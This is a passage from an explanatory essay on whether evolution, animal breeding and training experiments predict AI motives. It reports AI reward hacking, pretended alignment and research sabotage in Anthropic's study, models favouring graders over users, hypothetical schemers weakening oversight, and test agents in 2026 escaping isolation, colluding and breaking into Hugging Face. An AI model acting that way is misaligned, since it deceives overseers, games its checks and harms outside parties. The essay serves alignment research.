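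To copy evolution, a developer would have to train millions of small learners from scratch, delete them all and then slightly adjust how the next batch learns. Developers instead put most of their computing power into a single large model, because that works better. OpenAI, for example, could predict some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, so it did not need to repeat the full run many times. Researchers have tried training one learner inside another. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on the inner learner as on the outer one, and later work got similar results with most or all of the inner part removed.

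Pope says that for AI to repeat the human jump for the same reasons, a developer would have to create an inner learner whose own training objective leaves out what people want, give it roughly a billion times the resources of the outer process, and then let it run without supervision. He compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. When its cars explode, other manufacturers learn nothing about the safety of their own cars.

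He still thinks AI systems could improve very fast by doing AI research or by gathering their own training data, for example by running biological experiments. He expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of culture and easier to study beforehand. He also expects safety methods to keep working after most advances. For example, a method for training models on human preferences should still work after someone finds a more efficient way to train the underlying network, though it may need some ordinary engineering to adapt it.

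Pope's account explains well why human progress accelerated so much, but it leaves open how humans became able to accumulate culture in the first place. If that ability depended on changes in the brain, such as those behind language, then a fairly modest change in the learner produced an enormous gain. AI developers could come across a similar change without recognising it. Explaining the speed of human progress also doesn't address the second half of Soares's prediction, that good behaviour will fail to carry over.

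### Byrnes on ideas that accumulate

In his review, Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions. But he thinks Pope explains only part of what culture does. Progress needs people to produce and pass on ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Pope concentrates on how people pass on ideas, which language models can also do.

Byrnes's example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, despite getting no new data from outside. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, improved at chess in a similar way because the rules determine who has won. In mathematics, software can check whether a proof is correct. But no program can certify a good argument in law, economics or military strategy, so people have to judge whether an idea makes sense,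 and they get better at this even when nothing outside them supplies the right answers.

Byrnes therefore rejects Pope's suggestion that AI systems would be limited by how fast they could gather data. He says that experiments matter, but that people need ideas to decide which experiments are worth doing, and that someone with a better theory can sometimes make a discovery from papers that others published years ago.

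Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" to mean the point at which AI can do all of this in any field without people. Such a system would keep creating options and ideas that its training never covered, and its motives would have to hold up each time. He also argues that the human case has been a continuing process, not a single jump that ended once culture began. Our brains have changed little in 100,000 years, yet we have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons, and he thinks Ev would be even more shocked if she came back after another 100,000 years.

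Pope and the researcher Beren Millidge have argued that good motives may carry over further than abilities, because it is usually easier to know what you want than how to get it. Byrnes says, for example, that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one. An AI that had absorbed human preferences could likewise apply them to inventions that nobody has made yet.

Byrnes accepts this if the AI is firmly motivated to do what people want. He is unsure whether that motive would survive as the AI repeatedly revised its understanding of the world, but he leans towards pessimism. He is right that passing on ideas isn't enough, since a society that passed on every idea without sorting them would mostly accumulate nonsense. But how an AI's motives would respond to its own discoveries depends on the kind of AI, and human history provides only one loosely similar case.

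### Systems that reason, take notes and help build their successors

Unlike the AI systems Pope had in mind in 2023, many of those from 2025 and 2026 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers use reinforcement learning to strengthen reasoning that leads to good answers. A reader of Pope's essay asked whether very long chains come close to meeting his three conditions, since a process inside the model runs for a long time between updates.

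The resemblance is only partial. Pope's estimate for a human generation has about 25,000 times as many steps as a chain of 50,000 words, and the steps in a chain don't change the weights. Another reader replied that training can strengthen the contents of a chain, whereas an animal's experiences can't pass into the genes of its young. The model also starts each chain with everything it learned earlier, including a good deal about what people value. But where developers score only the final answer, Pope's third condition is partly met, because nobody intervenes in the reasoning behind that answer.

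AI systems that save notes are a harder test of Pope's argument. What a model works out during a session normally disappears when the session ends, much as an animal's learning dies with the animal. Some systems now save notes to files that they can read later, which is a simple form of culture. A reliable way to combine what models learn across millions of sessions could produce a sudden gain through the mechanism Pope described. The gain would probably be smaller than it was for humans, because models already start with much of the written knowledge that humans took thousands of years to accumulate.

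The main difficulty is selecting what to keep. In a comment on *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Byrnes considers a language model that thinks for a while and then trains on its own conclusions. He thinks this might work a little at first, but that the model would eventually make mistakes, train on them and make more mistakes as a result, becoming "dumber and dumber". His prediction is about one method, and it seems weakest where a program can check the conclusions before the model trains on them.

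A commenter on Pope's essay calculates that a model trained on ten trillion words or fragments of words has had the equivalent of about 317,000 years of experience, counting each as one second. The commenter thinks AI systems' abilities would grow explosively if they learned from this experience as efficiently as people do, but doesn't expect such growth, because current training is so much less efficient.

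AI systems also help to build their successors by writing code, producing training data and grading other models' answers. Pope expected something like this, and he considered the use of AI to refine training data the riskier of his two routes to fast progress. He argued that models get their values more from their data than from their design, and that it is hard to predict what happens when each model learns from the last one's output over several rounds. Developers now do this routinely, so his expectation that safety methods will still work alongside new techniques for improving models is the part of his case that most needs evidence. He suggested testing it by combining a safety method with such a technique and measuring whether one interferes with the other.

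Fast progress from AI systems that do AI research would not confirm the analogy with evolution. In the comments on his review, Byrnes compares such systems to early humans breeding more intelligent descendants, which is not how humans got ahead. He reserves the term "sharp left turn" for AI that keeps learning on its own, and he said in early 2025 that this had not begun.

Byrnes therefore thinks that watching today's language models can't settle the dispute. The interview took place because the interviewer was surprised at how capable Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become while remaining friendly and willing to accept correction. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to follow, one that works more like a brain. His position is consistent, but it means that current models don't support his prediction either. Models have become far more capable since 2022, and some have misbehaved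 seriously, but none has gone through the single abrupt change that Soares described. This is modest evidence against the idea that existing methods lead to such a change, and hardly any evidence against Byrnes's prediction.

### Which differences matter

The control developers have over training weakens the analogy most. They can give feedback on behaviour at every step, choose the situations in which the model learns and change it when it does something they didn't want. Evolution's failure to make humans want to spread their genes is therefore a poor guide to how often developers will fail to give a model the goals they intend. Evolution also discarded what each generation learned, which makes the analogy a weaker basis for forecasting sudden progress in AI, though this difference matters less for AI systems that discard what they learn in use.

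If two motives lead to the same behaviour in every training example, even a billion updates give no feedback on the difference between them, so the number of updates matters less than it seems to. Detailed feedback helps only if the motives would lead to different behaviour in some of the examples, or if the learning method happens to favour the right motive.

Some differences make AI training more worrying than evolution. An animal can deceive its rivals, but its reproductive success still depends on how many descendants it actually leaves. A model's score often depends on how a person or another program rates its answer, so the model can earn a higher score by merely appearing to have done good work. Similarly, developers who retrain a model whenever they notice a bad motive may remove the motive, or they may only teach the model to stop showing it.

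Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, but a language model's training data includes text about rewards, tests and the companies that train AI. The model can represent what its developers want, which makes it easier for training to give it the same goals. But it can also represent the score used to train it, and could end up pursuing that instead.

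## Selective breeding as a closer comparison

Nobody directs natural selection, but an animal breeder has much the same control as an AI developer. A breeder chooses which animals will have young, watches how the young turn out and can choose differently next time. Some critics of the argument from human evolution therefore think breeding is the better precedent for training. Breeding also has a long experimental record.

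### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human preferences, compares AI training to selective breeding in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky. He calls natural selection "a relatively weak analogy" for AI training, mainly because developers can deliberately shape training. He imagines breeding humans to be friendly and corrigible, meaning willing to let others correct them, and thinks they would quite probably show both traits across the whole range of things people do today.

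That limit matters because he is less confident about people whose abilities or situations go beyond anything humans have known. But he thinks that if the smartest of the friendly humans ran the breeding carefully and never stopped, it would plausibly fail only at a level very far beyond current human abilities.

Christiano gives little argument for this judgement and calls it tentative. He is not generally optimistic, and writes in the same essay that there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will permanently take control from humanity.

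One reason Christiano has given elsewhere is that evolution did not select human motives for how well they would hold up in new conditions. A breeder who wanted people to value nourishment over sweetness could have let them choose between a sweet food with no nourishment and a filling but bland one, and bred only from those who chose the filling food. Developers can likewise train an AI on cases in which the motive they want and its likely substitutes lead to different behaviour. Christiano also thinks docility is an easier target than a precise goal such as spreading one's genes.

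Others have developed the comparison with dogs. People bred dogs to behave well in the homes and fields where they lived, so it does not matter whether dogs want to spread their genes. Most dogs have turned out well by the breeders' standard. Gradient descent is also more precise than breeding, which, like natural selection, has to wait for useful variants to appear. A language model can also learn from text what a good companion is.

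Developers also choose what to reward, much as breeders choose which traits to select. Human learning is different because parents can't choose what a child's brain finds rewarding, and it may find bullying rewarding. But a superintelligent dog could still be dangerous, because it might love its owners and yet prefer to replace them with owners who threw the ball more often.

An article on Human Progress defines domestication as human control over reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this definition, because most choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated because people decide which ones to develop and release. But Boudry thinks AI systems could be a grave danger if they went feral and reproduced without supervision.

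### Belyaev and Trut's foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. He started with 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms. An experimenter put a hand into each fox's cage, and Belyaev bred from the foxes that reacted with the least fear.

Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from the beginning and later ran it, reported in 1999 that the team usually bred no more than about one male in twenty and one female in five. By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. The team added a class for these animals at the top of its original scale and called it "elite". Elite pups made up 18% of the tenth generation and 35% of the twentieth.

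The fox breeders raised their standard once the animals had met the old one, which is the kind of process Christiano has in mind. The experiment is also good evidence that selecting on behaviour can change how an animal feels about people, since the foxes came to seek human contact when no one was offering food.

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) showed that Belyaev used farmed foxes whose ancestors came from Prince Edward Island in Canada, where the first fox farm opened in 1887. Many retellings say instead that he turned wild foxes into something like dogs in ten generations. Most captive foxes in the early days of farming would not breed, and females often ate their young. The farmers selected openly for fur, but experts at the time thought docile foxes bred better, and a photograph from 1922 shows a breeder holding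 one in his arms. The same breeder sent 65 pairs to Russia in 1928 to start a fur industry there. All the maternal lineages in a sample of 24 foxes from Belyaev's experiment traced back to Canada.

Belyaev was therefore selecting among differences that already existed. Lord and colleagues think this explains why the change was so fast. They also mention that he tried the same with wild river otters, but few bred in captivity and he gave up.

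Trut disputed how much the farm history explains, telling Science News that fewer than 10% of the farm foxes were neither very fearful nor very aggressive. The farm history could still matter, because even a trait that rare gives a breeder enough animals to select from. ScienceAlert reports that the critics don't doubt that Belyaev bred tamer foxes.

The correction makes the foxes a closer match for a language model. Before developers reward anything, the model has learned to produce friendly, servile, cruel and deceitful text. Reward then strengthens some of what it produces. Like Belyaev, the developers start with plenty of variation. But the correction also makes the foxes weaker evidence that selection can create a disposition that was absent at the start, and the otters suggest that it sometimes can't.

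### Muir's hens

The trait a breeder measures can matter as much as how strictly the breeder selects. Hens caged together peck each other, sometimes to death. If a breeder keeps the individual hens that lay the most eggs, some of them may have laid more because they bullied their cage mates, and selection will then spread the bullying.

The American geneticist William Muir caged hens with others that had the same father, and kept or rejected each family as a group. In 1996 he reported that yearly mortality in the group cages had fallen from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the fourth. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, mostly because more hens survived to lay.

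Hens from an unselected control line, kept one to a cage, had a death rate of 9.1%. By the fourth generation, the selected hens died at about the same rate in groups as the control hens did alone. Because the controls lived alone, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the fall from 68% was genetic and how much came from better conditions in later years. The selected hens also shared cages with close relatives, so Hamilton's rule would predict some restraint from the same design.

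Muir's work with hens supports the breeding comparison because the breeders found a harmful side effect, traced it to how they scored the hens and changed the scoring, which natural selection can't do. It also shows how a score that seems reasonable, such as eggs per hen, can reward aggression that nobody wanted. Developers who score each AI agent only on its own results could make the same mistake.

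### Traits that breeders did not choose

The foxes are also the most famous example of the side effects of breeding. Some of the tame foxes had floppy ears, curled tails or white patches, as many domestic animals do. Biologists call this set of traits the domestication syndrome. Belyaev thought that selecting for tameness had altered the regulation of several bodily systems at once and so produced the other traits.

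The evidence that tameness is genetically linked to traits such as white patches and curled tails is thin. White patches occurred in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, and curled tails in 9% and 1%. Ears that were late to stand up occurred in 0.23% and 0.17%, a very small difference. Lord and colleagues point out that the patches and the late ears already existed on the Canadian farms, and that chance alone can produce large differences between such small populations. They also found no data showing that the tamest foxes were the most likely to have these traits, as we would expect if the traits were genetically linked to tameness.

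In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Wright and colleagues accept some of the critics' points about the foxes' origins but say their criteria are so strict that they exclude features found in nearly all domestic animals. In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson reply that many of the comparisons behind this claim are invalid. One study, for example, compared domestic horses with "wild" horses that turned out to be descended from domestic ones. The only trait Lord and colleagues accept as common to domesticated animals is increased tameness, which is part of what "domesticated" means.

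Chickens are a better example. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised three strains of meat chicken under the same conditions. At 56 days, birds of a 1957 strain averaged 905 grams and birds of a 2005 strain averaged 4,202 grams. Fast growth has gone together with weak legs. In a 2008 survey of 51,000 British birds, Toby Knowles and colleagues found that 27.6% walked poorly at about 40 days old and 3.3% could hardly walk. Genes, feeding and lighting all affect how well the birds walk.

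Selection for growth also changed what the birds want. Breeders selected heavier birds, which favored those that kept eating past a healthy weight. The parents of meat chickens now have such large appetites that farmers ration their food to keep them healthy enough to breed.

Quantitative geneticists have a standard way to calculate such effects. Let x be growth and y the soundness of the legs. Their averages change in one generation by

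Δx = Gxx·βx + Gxy·βy

Δy = Gxy·βx + Gyy·βy

Here βx and βy measure how strongly the breeder selects on each trait directly. Gxx and Gyy measure the heritable variation in each trait, and Gxy measures how much inherited differences in the two traits go together. Gxy can be nonzero because one gene affects both traits or because genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together.

Suppose Gxx and Gyy are both 1, and Gxy is −0.5, so that genes for faster growth tend to weaken the legs. A breeder who selects only for growth (βx = 1, βy = 0) gains 1 unit of growth and loses 0.5 units of leg soundness. In Sober's terms, this is selection for fast growth and selection of weak legs.

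The breeder can prevent the loss by measuring and selecting on the legs too. Setting βy to 0.5 makes Δy zero but reduces the gain in growth to 0.75. If Gxy were −0.9, keeping Δy at zero would require a βy of 0.9 and reduce the gain to 0.19. So the breeder can often avoid side effects, but only by noticing the second trait and accepting slower progress on the first.

Purebred Dalmatians carry two copies of a gene variant that raises the uric acid in their urine and can cause bladder stones. The variant probably spread because it lies close to a gene that affects their spots. In the 1970s the geneticist Robert Schaible crossed a Dalmatian with a pointer, which has the normal variant, and then bred the descendants back to Dalmatians while keeping the normal variant. The resulting dogs had spots without the defect, but many breeders resisted registering them because of the pointer ancestor.

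Breeders selected bulldogs for flat faces, and many of the dogs struggle to breathe. Anyone can hear this, so the breeders must have noticed, but they continued because buyers liked the faces. AI developers could likewise know that a model flatters people and keep rewarding the flattery because users enjoy it.

Human Progress mentions a further limit, which is that cattle, sheep and pigs still fight when people try to slaughter them, even after thousands of years of domestication. The article says AI developers should aim higher, for systems that never resist being switched off. But farmers had little reason to breed animals that accept death, since an animal without fear of injury would be hard to keep alive until it was ready for slaughter. Livestock also inherited a strong survival drive from their wild ancestors, and a language model may not have one. The animals' resistance therefore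 shows that ordinary breeding leaves the drive in place, but not that breeders who tried to remove it would fail.

### A creature cleverer than its breeder

*Resources for Chapter 4*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, opens with a list of questions that includes how gradient descent differs from natural selection but nothing about breeding. People who share their view have responded directly to the comparison with breeding.

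One reply uses the example of tigers, which are bright orange but hard for deer to see because deer can't easily tell orange from green. Deer that spotted tigers put selection pressure only on the aspects of the tiger's coat that deer can see. AI developers may have similar blind spots, so a model could pass every test and still have a striking feature that none of them detects. Dog breeders also started from an animal whose basic nature they knew and could change only within limits, whereas a neural network starts from random weights and could turn out in many more ways.

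That last step is open to dispute, because networks tend to learn simple solutions more readily than complicated ones. A huge number of networks could pass the tests, but training may hardly ever produce most of them.

The other reply is that no breeder has produced an animal smarter than the breeder, or one that knew it was being selected. The foxes did not understand that the hand in the cage was a test. If some of them had, a fearful fox might have pretended to be calm to get into the warmer breeding shed.

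Suppose a tenth of the foxes are tame, a tenth only pretend to be, and the rest fail the breeder's test for tameness. If the breeder keeps all the foxes that pass, and the young resemble their parents, the next generation is half tame and half pretenders. Repeating the test for a hundred generations leaves the proportions the same, because both types always pass.

Suppose a hidden camera exposes one pretender in five in each generation. The ratio of pretenders to tame foxes then shrinks by a fifth each time. Pretenders fall to about 10% of the population after ten further generations, and to about 1% after twenty. But if some pretenders are better than others at spotting cameras, using the camera also selects for that skill. The breeder may end up with a small number of very good pretenders, or a large number if a few can always avoid the camera.

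Christiano accepts much of the worry behind this example. He writes that at some level of ability, AI systems with a very wide range of motives would do well in training, because doing well preserves their influence. But he sees nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI that would require a sudden jump from low to high intelligence, and he expects developers to keep training as intelligence gradually rises. At each stage, an AI nearly as capable as the new one could help people set the tests and judge the results, as if the breeder were always almost as clever as the animal.

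This answers the point about cleverness better than the point about knowledge. Language models already know about training and testing, so a model might be able to pretend even while its overseers are still ahead of it. Being ahead helps overseers design a better hidden camera, but they still have to think to use one. Help from earlier AI systems is also worth less if those systems have the same bad motive.

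### What each side needs to be true

Christiano's expectation depends on developers finding situations in which a friendly AI behaves differently from a merely compliant one, or on training that favours friendliness without such situations. Abilities also have to grow slowly enough for developers to catch a fault in one system before they rely on its successor. Developers must also be willing to act on what they find, even if doing so makes the product less capable or less popular. Breeders can meet this last condition, as with Muir's hens, but sometimes they don't, as with bulldogs.

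Yudkowsky and Soares can accept everything about foxes and hens. Their strong conclusion requires faults that developers can't measure, or that appear only when an AI has options it never had in training. These faults must also be serious enough to do irreversible harm before anyone can correct them. Weak legs in a chicken can be detected by watching it walk, and they never do irreversible harm of this kind because a farmer can always stop breeding from the bird.

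## Which motives training selects for, in theory and in experiments

Evolution, childhood and animal breeding give only indirect evidence about what a trained system will want. Researchers can also work out which motives a training method strengthens, then train a system and see what it does.

### What reward does to a network

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a clever enough system would not necessarily want its reward. Many AI researchers had assumed it would, because reinforcement learning trains a system to get as much reward as possible.

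His example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite: that seeing friends would be fun, that the pizza shop is nearby, that a hungry person with a slice in front of them should eat it. None of these thoughts is about reward, so the person becomes more eager to go out for pizza without coming to want reward for its own sake. If they had gone out thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would have strengthened that thought instead.

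Turner applies this to an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever the AI puts rubbish in a bin. The reward "chisels" into the network habits of thought about spotting rubbish and picking it up. If the AI later learns that the button controls its training, it has no obvious reason to press it. It even has a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to care about the button, and it would then leave the rubbish on the floor.

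Turner rejects the objection that, because training favours networks that get a lot of reward, it should favour networks that want reward. He cites human evolution as a counterexample and adds that training equally favours pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a game is the only red object, a network that heads for red objects scores as well as one that wants reward.

The second reply is more informative, but it still treats wanting reward as one of many motives that training could produce. Turner thought this motive was unlikely because a network would form other values before it had any idea of reward. That is plausible for a robot that starts from nothing, but a language model has been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so its early attempts may already include reasoning about scoring well. Turner has since withdrawn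 the argument for this reason. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

He also points out that people use "reward hacking" for two different things. A model that writes the expected answers into its code, so that the code passes the tests without solving the problem, has found an unintended way to score well, but it may not care about the score. A model that overwrites the program that calculates its reward is more likely to want reward itself.

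### The behavioral selection model

If training doesn't automatically make an AI want reward, we need a way to predict what else it might want. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed one in December 2025, called the behavioral selection model.

Their unit is the cognitive pattern, which can be anything in a network that influences its actions, from a desire to a rule of thumb. They ask which patterns would, through the actions they cause in training, do most to secure their own influence on the system after its release. They draw the possible consequences of an action as a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. A simplified version is a single chain:

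action → tests pass and users approve → high reward → training strengthens the pattern → the pattern has influence after release → long-term results, such as power

Three kinds of motive can do equally well in training, although they aim at different points in the chain.

| Motive | What it aims at | What it may do when nobody is scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | High reward, or influence after release | Act as if someone might be scoring, or fall back on other motives |
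| Schemer | A long-term goal for which it needs influence | Weaken oversight or try to gain power |
| Kludge, a patchwork of partial motives | Early links in the chain, such as passing tests and pleasing users | Carry on with habits that suited training |

Suppose a coding task has faulty tests that an AI can pass by cheating. A fitness-seeker cheats because it wants the reward. A schemer cheats because training might otherwise change it before it can pursue its long-term goal. A kludge cheats because it has picked up a habit of making tests pass. Developers see the same cheating in all three cases, so they would need to know the motive to predict what the AI will do next. Mallen thinks a kludge is unlikely to pursue a completely new strategy competently, whereas a capable fitness-seeker or schemer might.

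Fitness-seekers also differ among themselves. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen starts with an AI that wants high reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Another might care only about the return on its present action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the next one, and γ is a number, usually slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a single reward of 10 arriving two steps later gives a return of 8.1. When the only reward comes at the end, this AI ordinarily behaves like one that wants reward on the whole episode. It may be safer, because it's hard to seize power in one action, but Mallen doesn't find this very reassuring, since the AI might find ways to collude across its actions.

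A third type wants to be the system that does the work after release, even if it must give up reward now. Mallen suggests an "honest test" in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its training inside an isolated computer. If it believes the offer, an AI that wants immediate reward should set its reward to the maximum, even though this will show the developers what it wants. An AI that wants influence after release will behave well and wait. Developers who keep training away the motives they notice may therefore be left with the ones they can't notice, just as the fox breeder with a hidden camera might be left with the foxes that pretend best.

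### Why the starting tendencies matter

When several motives are equally successful in training, which one develops depends on what Mallen calls implicit priors, the tendencies of the network and the learning method to favour some motives over others regardless of score.

One such tendency is towards simplicity. Training on any task can strengthen a single aim that applies to all tasks, whereas only training on coding strengthens a habit specific to coding. This favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges.

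A schemer also has to reason that it should do well in training because this serves its long-term goal, and that it should stop if something else would serve the goal better. The AI never needs the last part during training, so that part may disappear and leave an AI that simply wants to do well. Sober and Wilson's altruistic parent similarly needed fewer links than the hedonistic one.

The motive that developers intend can also score as well as any other, provided they reward the right behaviour. As an invented example, suppose the intended motive starts with 100 times as much influence as a motive that cheats whenever that raises its score, and each round of training multiplies a motive's influence in proportion to its score. If both score the same, the ratio stays at 100 to 1 however long training lasts. But if developers reward some cheating, so that the cheating motive scores 1% higher,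 its relative influence grows by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, over 500 rounds, and it overtakes the intended motive.

The main weakness of the behavioral selection model as a tool for prediction is that real networks don't contain a fixed set of competing motives, and nobody has measured the starting ratio. The model gives a good list of motives that training won't remove, but choosing among them depends on priors estimated only by argument.

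Mallen expects AIs to have mixed motives. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, he includes AIs that want to do well by the selection process but also want other things. A small wish for long-term power might make little difference to an honest test that offers an immediate reward, but could matter when the AI sees a chance to undermine its developers without giving up much.

### The effect of reflection

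Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that the behavioral selection model leaves out what happens when an AI thinks about its own motives. Mallen agreed in a later clarification and wrote that this reflection might even be the main cause of AI motives. He compared this with people, whose motives depend heavily on culture as well as on natural selection.

He gives two reasons to think an AI would not keep seeking fitness after much reflection. First, a long-term goal gives an AI a reason to preserve that goal, but a desire for immediate reward gives it no reason to preserve that desire, so even a weak long-term goal could prevail. Second, the idea of reward gives little guidance in unfamiliar situations. For example, an AI with complete control of its own reward would still have to decide what to do next.

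Given this objection, the model can forecast only the motives an AI has when it leaves training. Even that forecast isn't entirely separate from reflection, because current AIs reason at length during training, and reward can strengthen the conclusions they reach about themselves. Mallen therefore concedes a good deal in the clarification but keeps the central point that similar behaviour in training can come from motives with very different consequences.

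### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; presented at a conference in 2022) gave the first clear demonstration of this in a trained network. It used a simple video game called CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin.

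In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so a network whose goal was to reach the coin would have earned the same reward as one whose goal was to go right. Going right was how the player got to the coin, so it helped earn the reward, unlike colour in Sober's sorting toy, which had no effect on the sorting.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained network still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from a failure of ability in which the player dies or gets stuck.

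A player running right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so a simple success rate can mislead. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an ordinary trained network got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline player got it in 55.50%. The trained network may have done better only because it was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

The network could also have learned "go to the wall" instead of "go right", because both fit its behavior. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the player pass through the wall. The player reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time.

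Their training method also included a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is coming. Its estimates were highest when the player was at the wall and did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. Training had produced two different proxies for the coin in two parts of the same system.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the network became much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and more such levels helped further. In a set of 100,000 levels, 2% is 2,000 levels in which the two motives would earn different rewards. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the last fifth of each training level, and the network then went for coins wherever they were.

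Results in other games were less encouraging. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they scattered the cheese over a small area near the corner, the network still relied on location, even though the cheese was no longer always exactly in the corner. This changed only when the area became quite large.

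In another maze, they rewarded a network for reaching a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training did not indicate whether colour or shape mattered, so the result shows only which of the two was easier to learn with that method.

A proxy can also replace the goal when the two don't match perfectly in training. The researchers trained a network on a game where keys open chests and only opening chests earns reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the network made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen.

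CoinRun shows that a correct reward can leave a network's goal undetermined, and that a few well-chosen examples can determine it. But these were small networks that started with no knowledge, and "goal" here describes a pattern of behaviour. Langosco and colleagues count behaviour as goal-directed if an agent pursuing some reward would be more likely to produce it than a simple mechanism would, which they could calculate only in a tiny grid world. CoinRun therefore doesn't show that the network wanted to go right in the way a person might.

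### Reward hacking that spread to other behaviour

The designers of CoinRun rewarded exactly what they wanted, but language models often learn from flawed tests that give high scores to work nobody wanted. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat on such tests.

*Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the study, quotes the researchers' description of their method. They took a model trained only to predict text, gave it hints about how to cheat, and trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. As expected, the model learned to cheat. At the same point in training, it also began to do things they had not trained it to do, including considering malicious goals, cooperating with bad actors, pretending to share its developers' aims and sabotaging research.

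When the researchers instead described the cheating as acceptable during training, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear. *Anthropic Study Ties ‘Reward Hacking’ to Broad Misalignment*, a Particle.news digest, reports that misalignment fell by roughly 75–90%, while the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

The models cheated at nearly the same rate but behaved very differently elsewhere, so the cheating alone can't explain the difference. One plausible explanation is that a model trained on human writing has learned that people who cheat against their instructions tend to be dishonest in other ways, while people who cheat with permission are only doing what they were told.

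The behavioral selection model suggests a compatible explanation. When the instructions forbid cheating, an obedient model earns less reward than one that cheats. If the instructions permit cheating, the obedient model can cheat too, so training need not replace obedience with another motive. Researchers call giving this permission "inoculation prompting", and Mallen expects it to help even if it doesn't remove fitness-seeking completely.

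We can learn little from the study about how often ordinary training goes wrong, because the researchers supplied the hints. Such remedies may also work only partly. According to the digest, further training on human preferences improved the model's behaviour in chat but left problems in coding and in tasks where it acted on its own. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns more generally that common remedies can hide this kind of misbehaviour, so that it appears only when the situation triggers it.

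### Separating the grader from the user

To distinguish a model that wants to help from one that wants a high score, researchers need a situation in which the two would behave differently. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, created such situations in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They changed what a model believes about its grader, the person or program that scores its work.

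They trained a copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks that described a world in which graders reward one coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. A second copy learned the reverse. Some versions set the grader against the user, or against a fictional European law. The measure was

grader gap = rate(the grader favours the style) − rate(the grader opposes it)

where each rate is how often that copy uses the style. If the first copy used it 70% of the time and the second 25%, the gap would be 45 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership or the user would have a negative gap.

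The researchers applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to widen as reinforcement learning continued. The gaps stayed small when the researchers set two other authorities against each other, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

Its honesty also came to depend on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or finishing the job. This belief affected the early version much less.

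As a check, they tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model, which Redwood judged to have learned cheating less strongly, changed much less.

This is better evidence about motive than a model's written reasoning, because the researchers changed a belief and the behaviour changed with it. But the test doesn't show why the model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal, so a fitness-seeker and a schemer could both have a large gap.

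### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigated why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

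OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. The test's designers estimated that 30–40% of the programs couldn't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

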